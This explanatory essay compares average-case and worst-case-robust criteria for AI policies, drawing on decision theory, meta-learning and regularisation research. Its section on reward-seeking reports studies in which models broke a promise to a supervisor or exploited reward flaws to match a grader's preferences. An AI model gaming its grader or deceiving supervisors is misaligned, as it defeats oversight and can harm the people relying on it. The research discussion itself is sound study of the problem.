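# Whether training and deployment favour average-case or worst-case-robust AI policies

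## What is the difference between average-case and worst-case policies?

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In present-day AI systems, the rule is usually a trained neural network that takes in text, images or sensor readings and produces words, software commands or motor movements. Policies with similar average scores can differ a great deal in how they fail. An average-case policy maximises expected reward over some distribution of situations, but may fail badly in a few of them. A worst-case-robust policy maximises the value it can guarantee over a stated set of situations, which usually lowers its average reward. Which kind AI developers end up with depends on how they train their systems and how they, their customers and regulators decide what to use.

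Training adjusts a network's parameters, the many values on which its behaviour depends. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in some situation and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An algorithm then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the reward, and this process repeats many times. Most such algorithms are versions of gradient descent, which uses calculus to find that direction. The training distribution is the set of situations that arise during this process, together with how often each occurs. Situations after release have their own distribution, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift.

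Selection is any process that keeps some policies and discards others based on their results. Gradient descent counts as selection because each step moves away from parameter values that score worse. Developers also select when they train several versions and release one, as do customers when they drop one product for another. Some selection uses a threshold, such as a release gate, which is a test that a system must pass before deployment, whatever its average score. Much of the disagreement about selection concerns tail risk, the danger from rare, severe outcomes.

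### One example, four criteria

Suppose an AI system does maintenance jobs on company databases, and before each job there is a small probability $p$ that the backup is corrupt. The "fast" policy starts work at once. It earns a reward of 1 if the backup is sound and loses 50 if it is corrupt, because the data are then permanently lost. The "steady" policy checks the backup first, which takes time, so it earns only 0.4, but it earns this on every job.

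The standard way to compare them is expected utility. Write $R(\pi, s)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ gets in situation $s$, $P$ for the distribution of situations, and $u$ for a utility function that turns rewards into how much they matter. The best policy solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[u(R(\pi, s))\big].$$

A risk-neutral chooser values a gamble at its expected payoff, so $u(x) = x$. The fast policy then scores $(1-p) \cdot 1 - 50p = 1 - 51p$. When $p$ is 1%, this is 0.49, and fast beats steady. The two policies score the same at $p = 0.6/51$, or about 1.18%, and steady is better above that. So an error of a fifth of a percentage point in the estimate of $p$ is enough to reverse the choice.

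Suppose now that the company does not know $p$ and can say only that it lies between 0.5% and 2%. The maximin criterion takes the whole range as an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a set of distributions any of which might be the true one, and picks the policy with the best guaranteed average:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[R(\pi, s)\big].$$

Fast does worst at 2%, where it averages −0.02. Steady guarantees 0.4, so steady is the maximin choice. But if the company could narrow the range to between 0.5% and 1%, fast would guarantee 0.49 and become the maximin choice. "Worst case" is therefore defined only once someone has specified which cases to consider.

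The set can also contain single situations instead of distributions, in which case the policy is judged only by the −50, however rare it is. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, calls this robust optimisation and warns that treating every case in the set equally can make it too conservative for practical use. Distributionally robust optimisation, which uses a set of distributions, was a response to that complaint. It still weights outcomes by their probabilities, but assumes the worst distribution in the set.

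Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes a different approach: it accepts a single distribution but looks only at its bad end. It is the average result within the worst fixed share $\alpha$ of cases. In the notation of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), where $Z$ is the total reward and $\mathrm{VaR}_\gamma(Z)$ is the reward at the $\gamma$ quantile (roughly, the level that only a share $\gamma$ of cases fall below),

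$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_{\gamma}(Z)\, d\gamma .$$

For the fast policy with $p$ at 1%, the worst 5% of jobs consist of the 1% that lose 50 and another 4% that earn 1. Their average is $(0.01 \times (-50) + 0.04 \times 1)/0.05 = -9.2$. Steady's CVaR is 0.4 whatever the share, because it earns 0.4 on every job. Raising $\alpha$ moves CVaR from the worst case towards the ordinary average, which it equals at $\alpha = 100\%$. In this example, fast overtakes steady only when $\alpha$ exceeds 85%.

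Minimax regret, finally, compares a policy with the best that anyone could have done. A policy's regret under a distribution is its shortfall from the best policy for that distribution, and the criterion makes the largest such shortfall as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \Big( \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{P}[R(\pi', s)] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[R(\pi, s)] \Big).$$

When $p$ is between 0.5% and 2%, the fast policy's largest regret is 0.42, at $p$ = 2%. The steady policy's largest regret is 0.345, at $p$ = 0.5%, where the fast policy would have averaged 0.745.

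| Criterion | Fast | Steady | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, $p$ = 1% | 0.49 | 0.4 | fast |
| Lowest expected reward, $p$ from 0.5% to 2% | −0.02 | 0.4 | steady |
| CVaR over the worst 5%, $p$ = 1% | −9.2 | 0.4 | steady |
| Largest regret, $p$ from 0.5% to 2% | 0.42 | 0.345 | steady |

The cautious criteria lead to the same choice here, but they can lead to different ones. If the range were only 0.5% to 1.5%, steady would still be the maximin choice, because fast could average as little as 0.235. But the minimax regret choice would change to fast, whose largest regret would fall to 0.165 while steady's stayed at 0.345.

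Some settings give a practical reason to prefer regret. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) points out that an unrestricted uncertainty set can contain an environment in which every reward is zero. All policies then have the same worst case, so maximin cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. Regret avoids this by comparing each policy with the best one for the same environment, so losses that no policy could have avoided don't count.

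### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

People who prefer steady at a known 1% are risk-averse, meaning they value a gamble at less than its expected payoff. Expected utility can represent this preference with just a concave utility function, which flattens as rewards rise, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. For instance, if each unit lost counts double, fast's expected utility at 1% is $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$, which is lower than steady's.

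Another way to express caution is to subtract a penalty for variance from the average, as Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) do in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* when they distinguish kinds of agent. Fast's variance at 1% is about 26, so a penalty of 0.004 per unit is enough to make steady the preferred policy. A variance penalty departs from the expected-utility framework, as they note, whereas a concave utility function stays within it. With either method, the chooser takes a single set of probabilities as given.

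Ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. The classic demonstration comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989) gives a clear version. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, while urn B holds 100 black or red balls in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays \$100. Many people do not care which colour they bet on but strictly prefer to bet on urn A.

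No single prior (an assignment of probabilities made in advance) fits this pattern. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than on black from B must think that black has a probability below one half in B, and if they would also rather bet on red from A, they must think the same of red. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't both be below one half. A concave utility function doesn't explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two outcomes, \$100 or nothing.

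Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by assuming that people hold a set of priors about urn B and judge each bet by the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it. If the chance of black in B could be anything from 40% to 60%, the lowest expected value of a bet on either colour is \$40, compared with \$50 for urn A. They proved that a chooser behaves this way exactly when its preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. Most are standard in decision theory, but the one that accounts for ambiguity aversion is about hedging. It requires that a person who is indifferent between two bets find a random mixture of them at least as good as either. With urn B, such a mixture can replace an unknown probability with a known one. If a person bets on black when a fair coin lands heads and on red when it lands tails, the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains.

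An agent can be averse to ambiguity without being averse to risk. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe a game with two boxes of marbles. In one round, the left box always pays zero, while the right box's payoffs vary but average zero. A risk-neutral, ambiguity-averse agent is indifferent between them. In another round, some marbles in the right box have unknown payoffs, and the same agent chooses the left box. If the agent were told to assume a uniform distribution over the unknown payoffs, it would lose its aversion to the right box and become indifferent again, because it is risk-neutral.

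Whether the aversion is a mistake is still disputed. Some hold that an agent that cannot settle on a prior is irrational, while others hold that it is irrational to act confidently on a made-up prior. The dispute matters less as evidence comes in, because the priors in the set converge and the lowest expected utility approaches ordinary expected utility. It still matters where evidence is thin, as it is for most rare events.

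### Why the two ideals overlap

Average-case and worst-case reasoning are much more closely related than they appear in Ellsberg's urn problems. Abraham Wald studied how to choose a decision rule without knowing which distribution produces the data. He compared Bayes solutions, which minimise expected loss averaged over a prior, with minimax solutions, which minimise the largest expected loss. (Minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the smallest utility.) In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) showed that under fairly weak conditions a minimax solution is a Bayes solution for the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes the best possible rule's expected loss as large as possible.

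The reasoning runs through a game. One player picks a policy $\pi$ and an opponent picks a prior $\beta$ over environments, neither seeing the other's move, and the policy's expected utility $U(\pi, \beta)$ is the first player's gain and the opponent's loss. The game has a value if

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\beta} U(\pi, \beta) = \min_{\beta} \max_{\pi} U(\pi, \beta).$$

When the maximin and minimax values are equal, the maximin policy and the opponent's prior are best responses to each other. The maximin policy therefore maximises expected utility under that prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the equality for reinforcement learning with finitely many environments, states and actions, a known reward function, a fixed time limit and policies that may act at random.

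In the database example, the maximin policy is Steady, which a plain expected-reward maximiser would also choose if it were certain that $p$ is 2%.

Randomising can reduce the largest regret. If the company skips the check on a random 45% or so of jobs, its largest regret drops to 0.19, roughly half of what steady alone can achieve. The least favourable prior for regret puts 45% of its weight on $p$ = 2% and 55% on $p$ = 0.5%. The expected value of $p$ is then 1.18%, exactly the point at which fast and steady perform equally well, so the choice between them is as hard as it can be. The same structure appears in *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), which applies Wald's theorems to the decision whether to adopt a measure that may help or harm. Its least favourable prior is symmetric between help and harm. The prior cannot put all its weight on an effect of zero, because a wrong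 decision would then make no difference.

A policy can be optimal against the right pessimistic prior and still lack the theorem's worst-case guarantee. Fast, steady and every mixture of them are equally good responses to the 45/55 prior, but only one mixture keeps the largest regret down to 0.19. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that for an arbitrary decision problem the theorem's equality can fail and a least favourable prior need not exist. Wald's result also does not reconcile the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns with a single prior. It supplies one prior for one choice from a fixed list of options, whereas a person who would pay a small fee to bet on urn A, whichever colour carries the prize, needs a different prior for each colour.

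CVaR has a similar double reading. Besides being the average of the worst share $\alpha$, it equals the lowest expected reward over all reweightings of the original distribution that multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \min_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[Z], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1,$$

where $\xi$ is the factor applied to each outcome. This form comes from Rockafellar, Uryasev and colleagues, according to *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021). For a share of 5% the largest permitted factor is 20. The most pessimistic reweighting raises corrupt backups from 1% of jobs to 20%, and fast's ordinary average in that altered world is $0.2 \times (-50) + 0.8 \times 1 = -9.2$, the same number as before. A chooser who ranks these two policies by CVaR at 5% will agree with a risk-neutral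 chooser who believes that backups fail twenty times as often as they do.

CVaR is an example of a coherent risk measure. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues introduced the term in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999) for measures with four properties that they proposed any sensible measure of financial risk should have. Roughly, a position that always pays more is never riskier, adding a sure sum reduces the risk by that sum, doubling a position doubles its risk, and merging two positions creates no new risk. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, given one further technical condition, every coherent measure, not just CVaR, is an expected value under the worst distribution in some set. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes work by Bertsimas and Brown that puts this result to use by deriving an uncertainty set from a decision-maker's attitude to risk.

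So a policy that is optimal by a worst-case criterion is very often also optimal on average, for a distribution that gives bad cases more weight than their observed frequency. The useful question about any selection process is then which distribution it evaluates policies on. That could be the situations in the training data, those in a test suite, or a version of either that someone has reweighted to give failures more weight. The choice of distribution matters because the best policy when corrupt backups get 1% of the weight is the opposite of the best policy when they get 20%.

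Choosing a robust policy still requires judgement. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety community, argues that if designers are unsure what goal to give a system, averaging over possible goals only moves the difficulty to choosing the right probabilities. It recommends planning against an adversary with limited power to mislead the system, because that yields a guarantee. A commenter replied that specifying the right class of adversaries is probably not much easier than specifying the right class of goals. The reply seems correct, since the company in the database example still had to come up with the 2%. But an upper bound is often easier to defend than a point estimate, and a maximin policy needs only the bound.

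### Objective, behaviour and decision rule

Calling an AI system "risk-neutral" or "robust" can describe its training objective, its behaviour or its decision rule. The training objective is the quantity the algorithm is designed to maximise, such as average reward or conditional value at risk (CVaR). Behaviour is how the trained policy performs across situations, including how often and how badly it fails. The decision rule is how the policy chooses when it faces an explicit gamble, such as a choice between a certain payoff of 0.4 and a gamble with a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −50.

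None of these determines the others. If the database system is trained on average reward in an environment where 2% of backups are corrupt, the best it can do is check every backup. Its behaviour is then robust to corrupt backups, although its objective was average reward and it may have no aversion to gambles. Conversely, a system could follow a strict maximin rule and still regularly destroy data if the cases it considers don't include corrupt backups. Grau-Moya and colleagues deliberately produced another mismatch by keeping an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm but altering the training environment so that outcomes tended to go against the agent's own estimates. The resulting agents were risk-averse.

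The decision rule may not exist as a separate part of the network. Training on average reward over many tasks can yield a policy that acts as a Bayesian reasoner would, but Grau-Moya and colleagues stress that such a policy need not compute any beliefs internally. A network that always checks backups might weigh probabilities, or it might only have learned to check. Both kinds of network behave the same on familiar jobs, but they can behave differently on the first job where the check itself is the dangerous step.

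## What does training on an average score select for?

Training changes a network only through small adjustments to its parameters, and the average score sets the direction of each adjustment. We can see what training on an average score favours by looking at a single step.

### One step of training

In supervised learning, the network produces an output for each situation and a loss function measures how wrong the output is. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $P(s)$ for the frequency of situation $s$ in training and $\ell(\theta, s)$ for the loss in that situation. The average loss and its gradient are

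$$L(\theta) = \sum_s P(s)\,\ell(\theta, s), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \sum_s P(s)\,\nabla \ell(\theta, s).$$

Each training step moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the average loss. This gradient is the sum of the gradients for each situation, weighted by how often the situation occurs. If two situations have equally steep losses but one is a thousand times rarer, the rarer one contributes a thousandth as much. In practice, the algorithm estimates the sum from a random batch of cases. The proportions stay the same on average, but a rare case contributes nothing to most steps and far more than its average amount to a few.

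Rare cases have little effect on the average loss, and how much that matters depends on whether they compete with common cases for the same parameters. Suppose both depend on one parameter, $\theta$, and the loss is the squared distance from its ideal value, which is 0 for common cases and 1 for rare ones. If the rare cases have frequency $p$, the average loss is $(1-p)\theta^2 + p(\theta - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = p$. With $p$ at one in a thousand, the parameter ends up at 0.001, almost the same as if there were no rare cases. If the rare cases have a parameter to themselves, training eventually brings it to 1, but takes about a thousand times as many steps as it would for a parameter that every case uses. Large networks have room for many separate responses, which is one reason average-score training can produce good behaviour in rare situations, though situations that never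 come up in training have no effect on the parameters.

In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the policy gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and training raises the average reward $J$. For tasks with a single action,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s,a), \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

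The algorithm estimates this gradient from experience and makes each action the system tried more likely in proportion to its reward. Frequency now depends on both how often the situation arises and how often the policy then takes the action.

In the database example, the fast option earns 0.6 more than the steady one when the backup is sound and 50.4 less when it is corrupt. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy takes the fast option, set by a single parameter $\theta$ through the logistic function, $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the average score with respect to $\theta$ is then $q(1-q)(0.6 - 51p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of backups that are corrupt. When 1% are corrupt, the fast option scores higher on average by $0.99 \times 0.6 - 0.01 \times 50.4 = 0.09$, so training raises $q$ until the policy almost always skips the check.

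Training on an average does take rare disasters into account. Here 1% of the jobs supply nearly half of the total pull. But a disaster counts only in proportion to its frequency times the severity the reward function assigns it. The spread of outcomes has no effect of its own, so if fast and steady had the same average reward, the gradient between them would be zero, even though one of them sometimes destroys a database.

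In reinforcement learning, the policy also influences its own training data. If $q$ falls close to 0, the system rarely tries the fast option, so if backups later became more reliable, it would collect little evidence to correct its policy.

### Why training over many tasks gives Bayesian behaviour

The policy in the database example settles on one fixed habit, but a system with memory can also adjust to evidence as it arrives. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) works out what average-score training selects for in such a system. It studies meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks and so learns how to handle a new one.

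Predicting coin flips is the simplest example. Each episode uses a new coin, whose bias $h$ is drawn from a distribution $P(h)$. The network is not given $h$ and predicts each flip from the earlier flips in the same episode. Its memory resets between episodes.

1. Training minimises the average loss over coins and over sequences of flips, $\sum_h P(h) \sum_x P(x \mid h)\, \ell(\pi, x)$, where $x$ is the sequence. It estimates this average from sampled episodes.
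2. The loss depends on the flips and the predictions, but not directly on the coin. Among all the sampled episodes that begin with the history $x_{<t}$, the next flip $x_t$ therefore occurs with frequency $\sum_h P(h \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid h, x_{<t})$. This is the prediction that Bayes' rule gives. Nobody has to program the rule in, because it describes how often heads follows a given history in the training data.
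3. The lowest average loss comes from responding to every history in the way that is best for those frequencies.
4. The network can use the past only through its memory, so at the optimum the memory must hold everything about the past that helps with the future. If all biases are equally likely, that is just the number of heads and tails, and the best probability for heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). After three heads and one tail, it is 2/3.

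When the network trains on reward instead of prediction, the same reasoning leads to a policy that always takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, given what it has seen. This policy is Bayes-optimal for the training tasks. It is harder to find than the optimal predictor because the data depend on the policy and the best policy is unknown at the start, so the algorithm has to alternate between learning values and improving the policy.

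A Bayes-optimal policy is risk-neutral because its objective is an expectation. Ortega and colleagues warn that minimising expected loss ignores variance and produces strategies that are brittle when the model of the world is wrong.

The optimal policy is also ambiguity-neutral, because the distribution of training tasks acts as a single prior. Ellsberg's urn B holds black and red balls in an unknown proportion. If the urns in training held equal numbers of the two colours on average, the optimal policy values a \$100 bet on either colour at \$50, the same as a bet on urn A. If it can bet repeatedly, it may choose urn B first, because what it learns from an early draw can improve its later bets. This choice follows from maximising the average over the whole episode, though it can look like a taste for risk.

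Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks learn the Bayes-optimal solution, as the argument implies. They used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks (repeated choices between two slot machines with unknown payoffs), all with 20-step episodes and simple enough that the Bayes-optimal solution is known. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from that solution in their predictions and in the rewards they earned. Networks trained from different starting points behaved differently early in training, but all converged on the Bayes-optimal behaviour.

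Mikulik and colleagues also fitted a map from each network's memory states to the states of the Bayesian agent, then checked whether the agent gave the same output from the matching state. The outputs matched closely. The map in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks store more than they need. For example, a Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may be in two different states. The match in outputs is stronger evidence than similar states alone, since even untrained networks did well on the measure of state similarity in the bandit tasks.

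These are very small problems, though. The result holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it. Mikulik and colleagues say that either condition may fail in more complex cases, and they leave open what kind of imperfect policy training would then produce.

Language model developers don't set up episodes with coins, but Ortega and colleagues argue that the right conditions can arise unplanned. If an agent has finitely many memory states and reads an endless stream of data, it must return to some state repeatedly. The stretches between those returns then work like separate episodes, each with its own hidden task. Developers cannot easily control what a system learns this way, which Ortega and colleagues regard as an open problem for AI safety.

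### Changing the experience changes the attitude

Step 2 of the argument attributes the Bayesian behaviour to the statistics of the training data. If that is right, training the same algorithm on different data should produce a different attitude to risk. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this prediction with urns.

Their agents chose between two urns of ten marbles each. A green marble was worth 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. In the tests, the left urn held only white marbles, so it was worth zero, and the right urn held each of the 66 possible mixtures of the three colours in turn. The agents could see what was in both. Each training condition had five agents with different random seeds, and each agent met every mixture in 100 orderings of the marbles, making 33,000 decisions per condition.

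Agents trained on unmodified experience were close to risk-neutral and mostly took the right urn when it held more green marbles than red. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect that the remaining deviation came from noise in the gradients or from reinforcement learning's known tendency to overestimate values, but they did not investigate it.

They then tilted the outcomes of the draws. If $T(o \mid a)$ is the natural probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $\hat{V}(o)$ is the agent's own current estimate of what that outcome is worth, the training environment instead used

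$$\rho(o \mid a, \hat{V}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, T(o \mid a)\, e^{\beta \hat{V}(o)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative $\beta$ makes the outcomes that the agent values highly less common and those it values little more common. To a first approximation, the agent then values an action at

$$\hat{Q}(a) \approx \mathbb{E}[\hat{V}(o)] + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}[\hat{V}(o)],$$

which for negative $\beta$ is the average minus a penalty for variance.

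For an urn with five green and five red marbles, the formula with $\beta = -1$ raises the chance of red from 50% to 88% and lowers the average payoff from 0 to −0.76. (The approximation gives −1 because it is accurate only for small $\beta$.) An urn needs more than about 7.4 green marbles for every red one to have a positive average under this tilt. An agent that maximises its average reward in the tilted environment should therefore turn down an urn with eight green and two red marbles, even though its true average is 0.6.

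The trained agents behaved much like this. With $\beta = -1$ they chose the certain urn most of the time, and as $\beta$ rose they became more risk-seeking, especially for urns with highly variable payoffs. The environment drew several candidate outcomes and picked one using the exponential weights. An earlier version that picked one of two draws by its value made the agents too extreme.

The agents showed similar attitudes when they could not see the urns' contents and had 20 draws to discover them. Those trained with a zero or negative $\beta$ always began with the certain urn, which is sensible because all its marbles are alike and one draw reveals its value. Their choices were fairly stable after about eight draws.

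Training agents to be ambiguity-averse needed a more complex setup, because an agent first needs some signal that a situation is new. Grau-Moya and colleagues separately trained an ensemble of 20 agents on urns with red, white and green marbles. The agents learned similar values for those colours but disagreed about colours they had not seen. The researchers then trained another policy on the mean and spread of the ensemble's estimates, without showing it the urns. This policy's training included blue marbles, which were new to the ensemble.

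The final test used yellow marbles, which neither the ensemble nor the top policy had encountered. The ensemble's disagreement grew with the number of yellow marbles. As that number rose, the policy chose the certain urn more often if blue marbles had cost it money in training, and less often if they had paid well. Agents that collected marbles in a small grid world showed the same pattern when tested with new grey marbles. The ambiguity-averse agent in the grid world also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green marbles, because it had to steer around both the grey and the red ones.

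Both sets of experiments used an ordinary learning algorithm that maximises average reward. The agents became averse to risk because a run of draws went against their own estimates, and averse to ambiguity because the one kind of unfamiliar marble they met happened to reduce their reward. Average-score training therefore tends to produce policies that are risk-neutral only with respect to the rewards and frequencies they met in training, which can differ from the ones that matter to anybody else. The ambiguity results are also somewhat fragile, because they rely on blue marbles being a good guide to other kinds of novelty, and a policy whose early surprises all raised its reward will be bold with the next one.

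### Log loss and confident misses

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Developers minimise the average log loss, so frequency weighting still applies, but rare events affect log loss very differently from how they affect a plain count of correct answers.

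Suppose an event happens once in 100 cases. One forecaster gives it a probability of one in a million every time, and another gives it 1%. Both always expect the common outcome, so both are 99% accurate. But the overconfident forecaster has a log loss of $-\ln(10^{-6}) = 13.8$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when the event happens, and almost none in the other 99 cases. The other forecaster loses 4.6 nats when the event happens and about 0.01 in each of the other cases, for a total of 5.6. A forecaster who gave the event a probability of zero would have an infinite loss.

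Let $q$ now be the probability that the model gives the rare event, again set by one parameter through the logistic function. The gradient from each of the 99 common cases pushes that parameter down with strength $q$, and the gradient from the rare case pushes it up with strength $1-q$. These balance when $99q = 1-q$, so training settles at $q$ = 1%. The rare event therefore gets a low probability rather than zero. If the score were accuracy alone, any probability below one half would score equally well.

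Log loss also provides a kind of worst-case guarantee, because a predictor that is optimal on average has bounded regret on every task in its training distribution, including the rare ones. The Bayesian predictor from the coin example assigns each sequence a weighted sum of the probabilities that the possible tasks would give it. That sum is at least $P(h)$ times the probability under the true task $h$. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss can exceed that of someone who knew the task from the start by at most $\ln(1/P(h))$, however long the sequence is. For a task that makes up one in a million of the training tasks, the limit is 13.8 nats. Ortega and colleagues note that the average excess per step therefore shrinks to zero in proportion to one over the number of steps.

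The guarantee doesn't extend to action. A predictor can recover from early mistakes, but an agent may do something irreversible, such as deleting a database, before it works out which task it is in. Log loss also doesn't measure harm, so misjudging the probability of a comma adds as much to the loss as misjudging the probability of the correct drug dose by the same factor. If a model correctly gives some kind of error a probability of 1% and writes by sampling from its own probabilities, it will make that error about 1% of the time.

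### Does a policy selected by reward pursue reward?

The Bayesian results describe the best possible policy on the training distribution. Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds this policy, because whether it does depends on the network's memory, the algorithm and the complexity of the tasks. On inputs that never occurred in training, the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

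Even an optimal policy need not be aiming at reward. In the policy-gradient formula, reward is a multiplier that strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action. The formula doesn't require the network to represent reward or to choose actions in order to get it. A maintenance system that always checks backups earns the same reward whether it is aiming to keep databases intact, aiming for a high score, or just acting out of habit.

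People disagree about how often reward becomes a system's own goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, summarises two positions. Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued that reward becomes a system's own target only under conditions too narrow to apply to increasingly powerful future systems. The writer Gwern replied that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

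They are partly talking about different algorithms. A program that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward is built to pursue reward, whereas a policy network trained by gradient descent pursues it only if training happened to produce that aim. Language models are a harder case than either because their pretraining included text about reward and graders. Reasoning about how to please a grader can therefore appear early in reinforcement learning, and training will strengthen it whenever it increases reward.

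*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that the rival predictions about what powerful AI systems will want share a justification, namely that a system with any of these motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. The score alone therefore can't settle which motivation training produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives one reason to expect reward-seeking, which is that it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A system with an unrelated long-term goal would first have to work out that scoring well in training serves that goal. The difference matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, systems that behave identically in training can produce radically different results in deployment.

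*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. It used documents describing what the grader rewards to change models' beliefs about the grader, then observed whether their behaviour changed to match. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run focused on capabilities broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty.

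In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to exploit flaws in its reward. The average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preferences rose from 33% to 86%. They conclude that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, which counts against the view that reward-seeking hardly ever arises in practice. The model's motive is less clear. It might follow the grader because it seeks reward, or because it treats the grader's criteria as the best available evidence of what the task is.

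Either way, the behaviour matters for tail risk, because a system that follows its grader will be careful about whatever it believes the grader checks. If the database system comes to believe that its grader scores only speed, it has no reason to check the backups. Its training score would not reveal this problem if it came from jobs where the grader did penalise lost data.

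## Which parts of ordinary training push towards caution or risk?

Developers rarely maximise the plain average reward. They usually add penalties and random exploration, and rescale the rewards, mostly to keep training stable or to help the system find better solutions. As a side effect, several of these changes alter how the trained policy deals with uncertainty.

### The penalty for straying from a reference policy

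In training from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model, but subtract a penalty as its answers drift away from those of a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single choice among actions $a$, with reference policy $\pi_0$ and penalty strength $\tau$, training maximises

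$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;-\; \tau \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this is a worst-case problem in disguise. Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then subtracts an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the reward of each action, where a negative amount raises the reward. The adversary must respect the limit

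$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\tau} \le 1,$$

so it can lower the reward of one action only by raising the reward of another. Their proof covers long sequences of actions and other penalties, but for a single choice the argument is short.

1. The adversary reduces the average reward by $\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a)$. This equals $\tau \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \tau \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi_0(a) e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}}{\pi(a)}$.
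2. Because the logarithm is concave, the last sum is at most $\log \sum_a \pi_0(a) e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}$, which the limit keeps at or below zero. The adversary can therefore take away no more than the KL penalty.
3. It can take exactly that much by choosing $\Delta(a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$, which just satisfies the limit.

The penalised score is therefore the lowest average reward that the adversary can force on the policy, and maximising it is a maximin problem.

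Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each with equal probability, and $\tau = 1$. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)e^{r(a)/\tau}$, which is 0.731 for the first and 0.269 for the second. The adversary's best response changes the rewards by −0.380 and +0.620, so both actions are worth 0.620 and the policy can't gain by favouring either. A policy that always took the first action would average 1 instead of 0.731 under the original rewards, but the adversary could lower that by as much as 0.693, to 0.307.

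Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a similar result for an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many actions. In one of their simulated tests, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst place to move the hole. Policies trained with and without the bonus both succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 or 2 cm, only the policy with the bonus still worked, because it had learned many routes to the hole instead of one. This protection required a large bonus. Their guarantee against changed physics holds for a reward $r$ only if the developer trains on a more pessimistic version that includes $\log r$.

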